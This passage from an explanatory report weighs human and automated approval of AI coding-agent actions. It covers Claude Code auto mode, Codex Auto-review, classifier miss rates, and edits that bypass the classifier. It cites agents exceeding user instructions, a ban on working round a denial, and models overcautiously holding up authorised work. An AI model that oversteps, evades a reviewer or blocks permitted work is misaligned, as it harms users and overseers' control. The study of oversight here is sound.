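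The agent also needs to know whether a person refused or didn't answer. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, which documents an automated reviewer in the coding agent Codex, makes this distinction. After a denial, the agent must find a materially safer approach or ask the user, and it may not pursue the same result through a workaround. After a timeout, Codex tells the agent that the delay alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. A gate with human reviewers could do the same. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks end the process in Claude Code sessions where no user is present.

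*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. A gate's expiry rule should also depend on whether the action can be undone.

### Grouping requests

Reviewers spend part of each review finding out what the agent is working on. If they review several requests from the same task together, they need to do this only once. Suppose this step takes half of the usual three-minute review, and each of the two agents submits a request every four minutes on average.

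| Requests per group | Reviewing time per hour | Average wait for the group to fill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 minutes | None |
| 2 | 68 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 4 | 56 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 8 | 51 minutes | 14 minutes |

Reviewing the requests in groups of four just fits into one reviewer's hour, and groups of eight leave nine minutes to spare. When the reviewer isn't overloaded, grouping does more harm than good. If one agent sends 12 requests an hour, the response time is 7.5 minutes without grouping and at least 15 minutes with groups of four, half of it spent waiting for the group to fill.

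Grouping requests works only if the agent can continue without waiting for each answer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the agent complete a logical unit of work and present all its changes at once. The reviewer can then judge related actions together, but may overlook one harmful action among many harmless ones.

People seem to engage more with larger proposals. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections may reflect a preference for a different design, so the gap doesn't show that people catch more dangerous actions in plans.

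Software can also save reviewing time by assembling the evidence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested approval screens for actions that look harmless alone but complete a harmful sequence. Showing reviewers the relevant history accounted for most of the drop in unsafe approvals. Summarising its consequences was associated with a further drop and faster decisions, but with wide uncertainty. Participants also approved slightly fewer harmless requests, and a confident but wrong summary could mislead them.

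### Automated first-stage review

Software can also decide some requests before they reach a person, most simply by applying fixed rules. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), for example, a gate blocks listed dangerous actions, allows listed safe ones and sends the rest to a human. A sandbox, which confines the agent to an isolated environment, removes the need for many requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports, citing Anthropic, that automatically approving sandboxed actions cuts Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%.

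Now suppose a model first reviews the 30 requests an hour and clears 60% of them. The remaining 12 take up 60% of the reviewer's time, and the response time is 7.5 minutes. But the model will probably clear the easy requests and leave the hard ones. If these take four minutes each, they take up 80% of the reviewer's time, and the response time is 20 minutes.

The company must also count the harmful actions that the model wrongly clears. At the $3 threshold, the total value of review for the 30 requests is about $390 an hour. The next table assumes that the model misses the same share of large and small losses, and that the human reviewer catches every harmful action that reaches them.

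| | Remaining reviews take 3 minutes | Remaining reviews take 4 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Holding cost per hour | $90 | $240 |
| Net saving if the model misses nothing | $300 | $150 |
| Net saving if it misses 17% of the expected loss | $234 | $84 |

If reviews take three minutes, automated review does better than the $179 from raising the threshold, as long as the model misses less than about 31% of the expected loss. If reviews take four minutes, automated review does worse even if the model misses nothing, unless the company also raises the threshold.

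*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this arrangement with people who don't work in software. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked. One group decided on every action. Another decided on only ten, including all seven that overreached, because a model had approved eight harmless actions in advance.

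| | Person decides everything | Model decides first |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 18 | 10 |
| Total time | 142 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% |

The time per prompt rose from about 8 seconds to 12, which supports the assumption that the remaining decisions take longer. The model cleared no overreaching action, so it did not directly cause the lower blocking rate, and with 78 people in the two groups the difference may be due to chance. Still, people weren't noticeably more careful with fewer prompts, though a session of 18 actions is probably too short to show much benefit from reduced fatigue.

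A third group set its own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. These participants chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, so they still had to make most decisions when they came up. They blocked only about 40% of overreaching actions.

### Automated approval in Claude Code and Codex

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a classifier replaces permission prompts. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan start in auto mode from version 2.1.283.

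In OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, a separate agent judges requests to act outside Codex's sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing agent, which approved 713. Codex found a safer approach after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. If the same share of the running example's 30 requests an hour went to the human reviewer, that person would receive about one request per eight-hour day.

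The developers have published these error rates:

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls | 0.9% of real requests to leave the sandbox |
| Missed actions that exceeded the user's instructions | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Missed attacks | 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 0.7% of synthetic cases in which hidden instructions misled the agent |

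The rates come from different tests, so they can't show which product is safer. Codex's false-alarm rate also covers only the small share of actions that leave its sandbox. Measured over all actions, the rate is 0.07%.

Both companies accept some misses to avoid false alarms. OpenAI did the same with its automated code reviewer because users tend to bypass tools that raise too many alarms. *DelegationBench* (2026) cites a study in which models were overcautious, holding up authorised work far more often than they let unsafe work through.

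Outside tests have found much higher failure rates on difficult cases. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode had an 81% miss rate in a stress test of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Many of the risky changes were file edits that never reached the classifier. These scenarios are much harder than ordinary work, but improving the classifier's judgement wouldn't help it catch edits that bypass it.

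*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing systems, including auto mode, on 682 tasks where an ordinary request could lead to harm. Between 14.8% and 21.2% of tasks ended in harm, depending on the system. The paper's new system, Caper, reduced this to 6.7%. Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, gives a model a report of what changed, and keeps the result or restores the earlier state.

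Caper's advantage was larger when the harmful code was hidden inside a tool that the command called. In these tasks, harm occurred 7.8% of the time with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% under the existing systems, and Caper blocked 1% of matching harmless tasks. These figures don't measure auto mode as Anthropic runs it, because Wu, Chen and colleagues used a different agent and classifier model.

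Caper can undo only local changes, so it couldn't take back a payment. A company could use the same idea for the clean-up script by running it on a copy of the database first. The reviewer would then see which rows the script deletes and might need less time to decide.

### Relief for reviewers or loss of human control

Anthropic favors automation, arguing that people who approve prompts all day provide little protection. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, while auto mode caught 89%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

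Trębacz and colleagues add that frequent prompts lead people to switch off the sandbox or allow whole classes of commands. A gate that prompts less often may therefore be safer than one that users disable.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that automation makes people worse at oversight. People who rarely do the work lose the skill and awareness they need to step in, and the cases left to them are often the hardest. If developers also use hasty approvals as training data, models may learn to produce work that is easy to approve rather than correct. Mitchell and colleagues would improve human review with breaks, training and better interfaces. They think better tools alone aren't enough, because tired people rarely study explanations closely.

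Automation can also make a company's written controls inaccurate. Hightower (2026), a newsletter writer on AI engineering, points out that a rule saying "the developer approves each action" no longer holds once auto mode is the default. The rule may have meant little even before then, because, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes, if approvals are a formality, the agent already has more autonomy than the policy says. At the company He and colleagues studied, automated review had also overtaken human review.

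Much of the dispute depends on whom the software replaces. Anthropic's testers worked in an artificial environment with no projects of their own at risk, so their 13.6% figure is a poor estimate for a trained reviewer protecting a production database. It is better evidence about developers who click through prompts while trying to finish something else. The comparison of flagged sessions better reflects real work, but users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier tasks.

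The two sides are closer on high-stakes actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to production systems, and Mitchell and colleagues support automated checks of anything that doesn't require judgement. Under both positions, a person would review the clean-up script, but auto mode, as Anthropic describes it, normally involves a person only after repeated blocks. If the classifier wrongly clears the script the first time, nobody reviews it. A company therefore needs a separate rule that sends every production deletion to a reviewer, whatever the classifier decides.

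Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues also recommend reserving some decisions for people so that they keep their skills. In the running example, sending the reviewer a random tenth of the requests that the model clears would add 1.8 requests an hour. With three-minute reviews, the response time would rise from 7.5 minutes to 9.7. The sample would also help the company estimate the model's miss rate, but slowly, because if 1% of cleared requests were harmful, the reviewer would see one about every seven working days.
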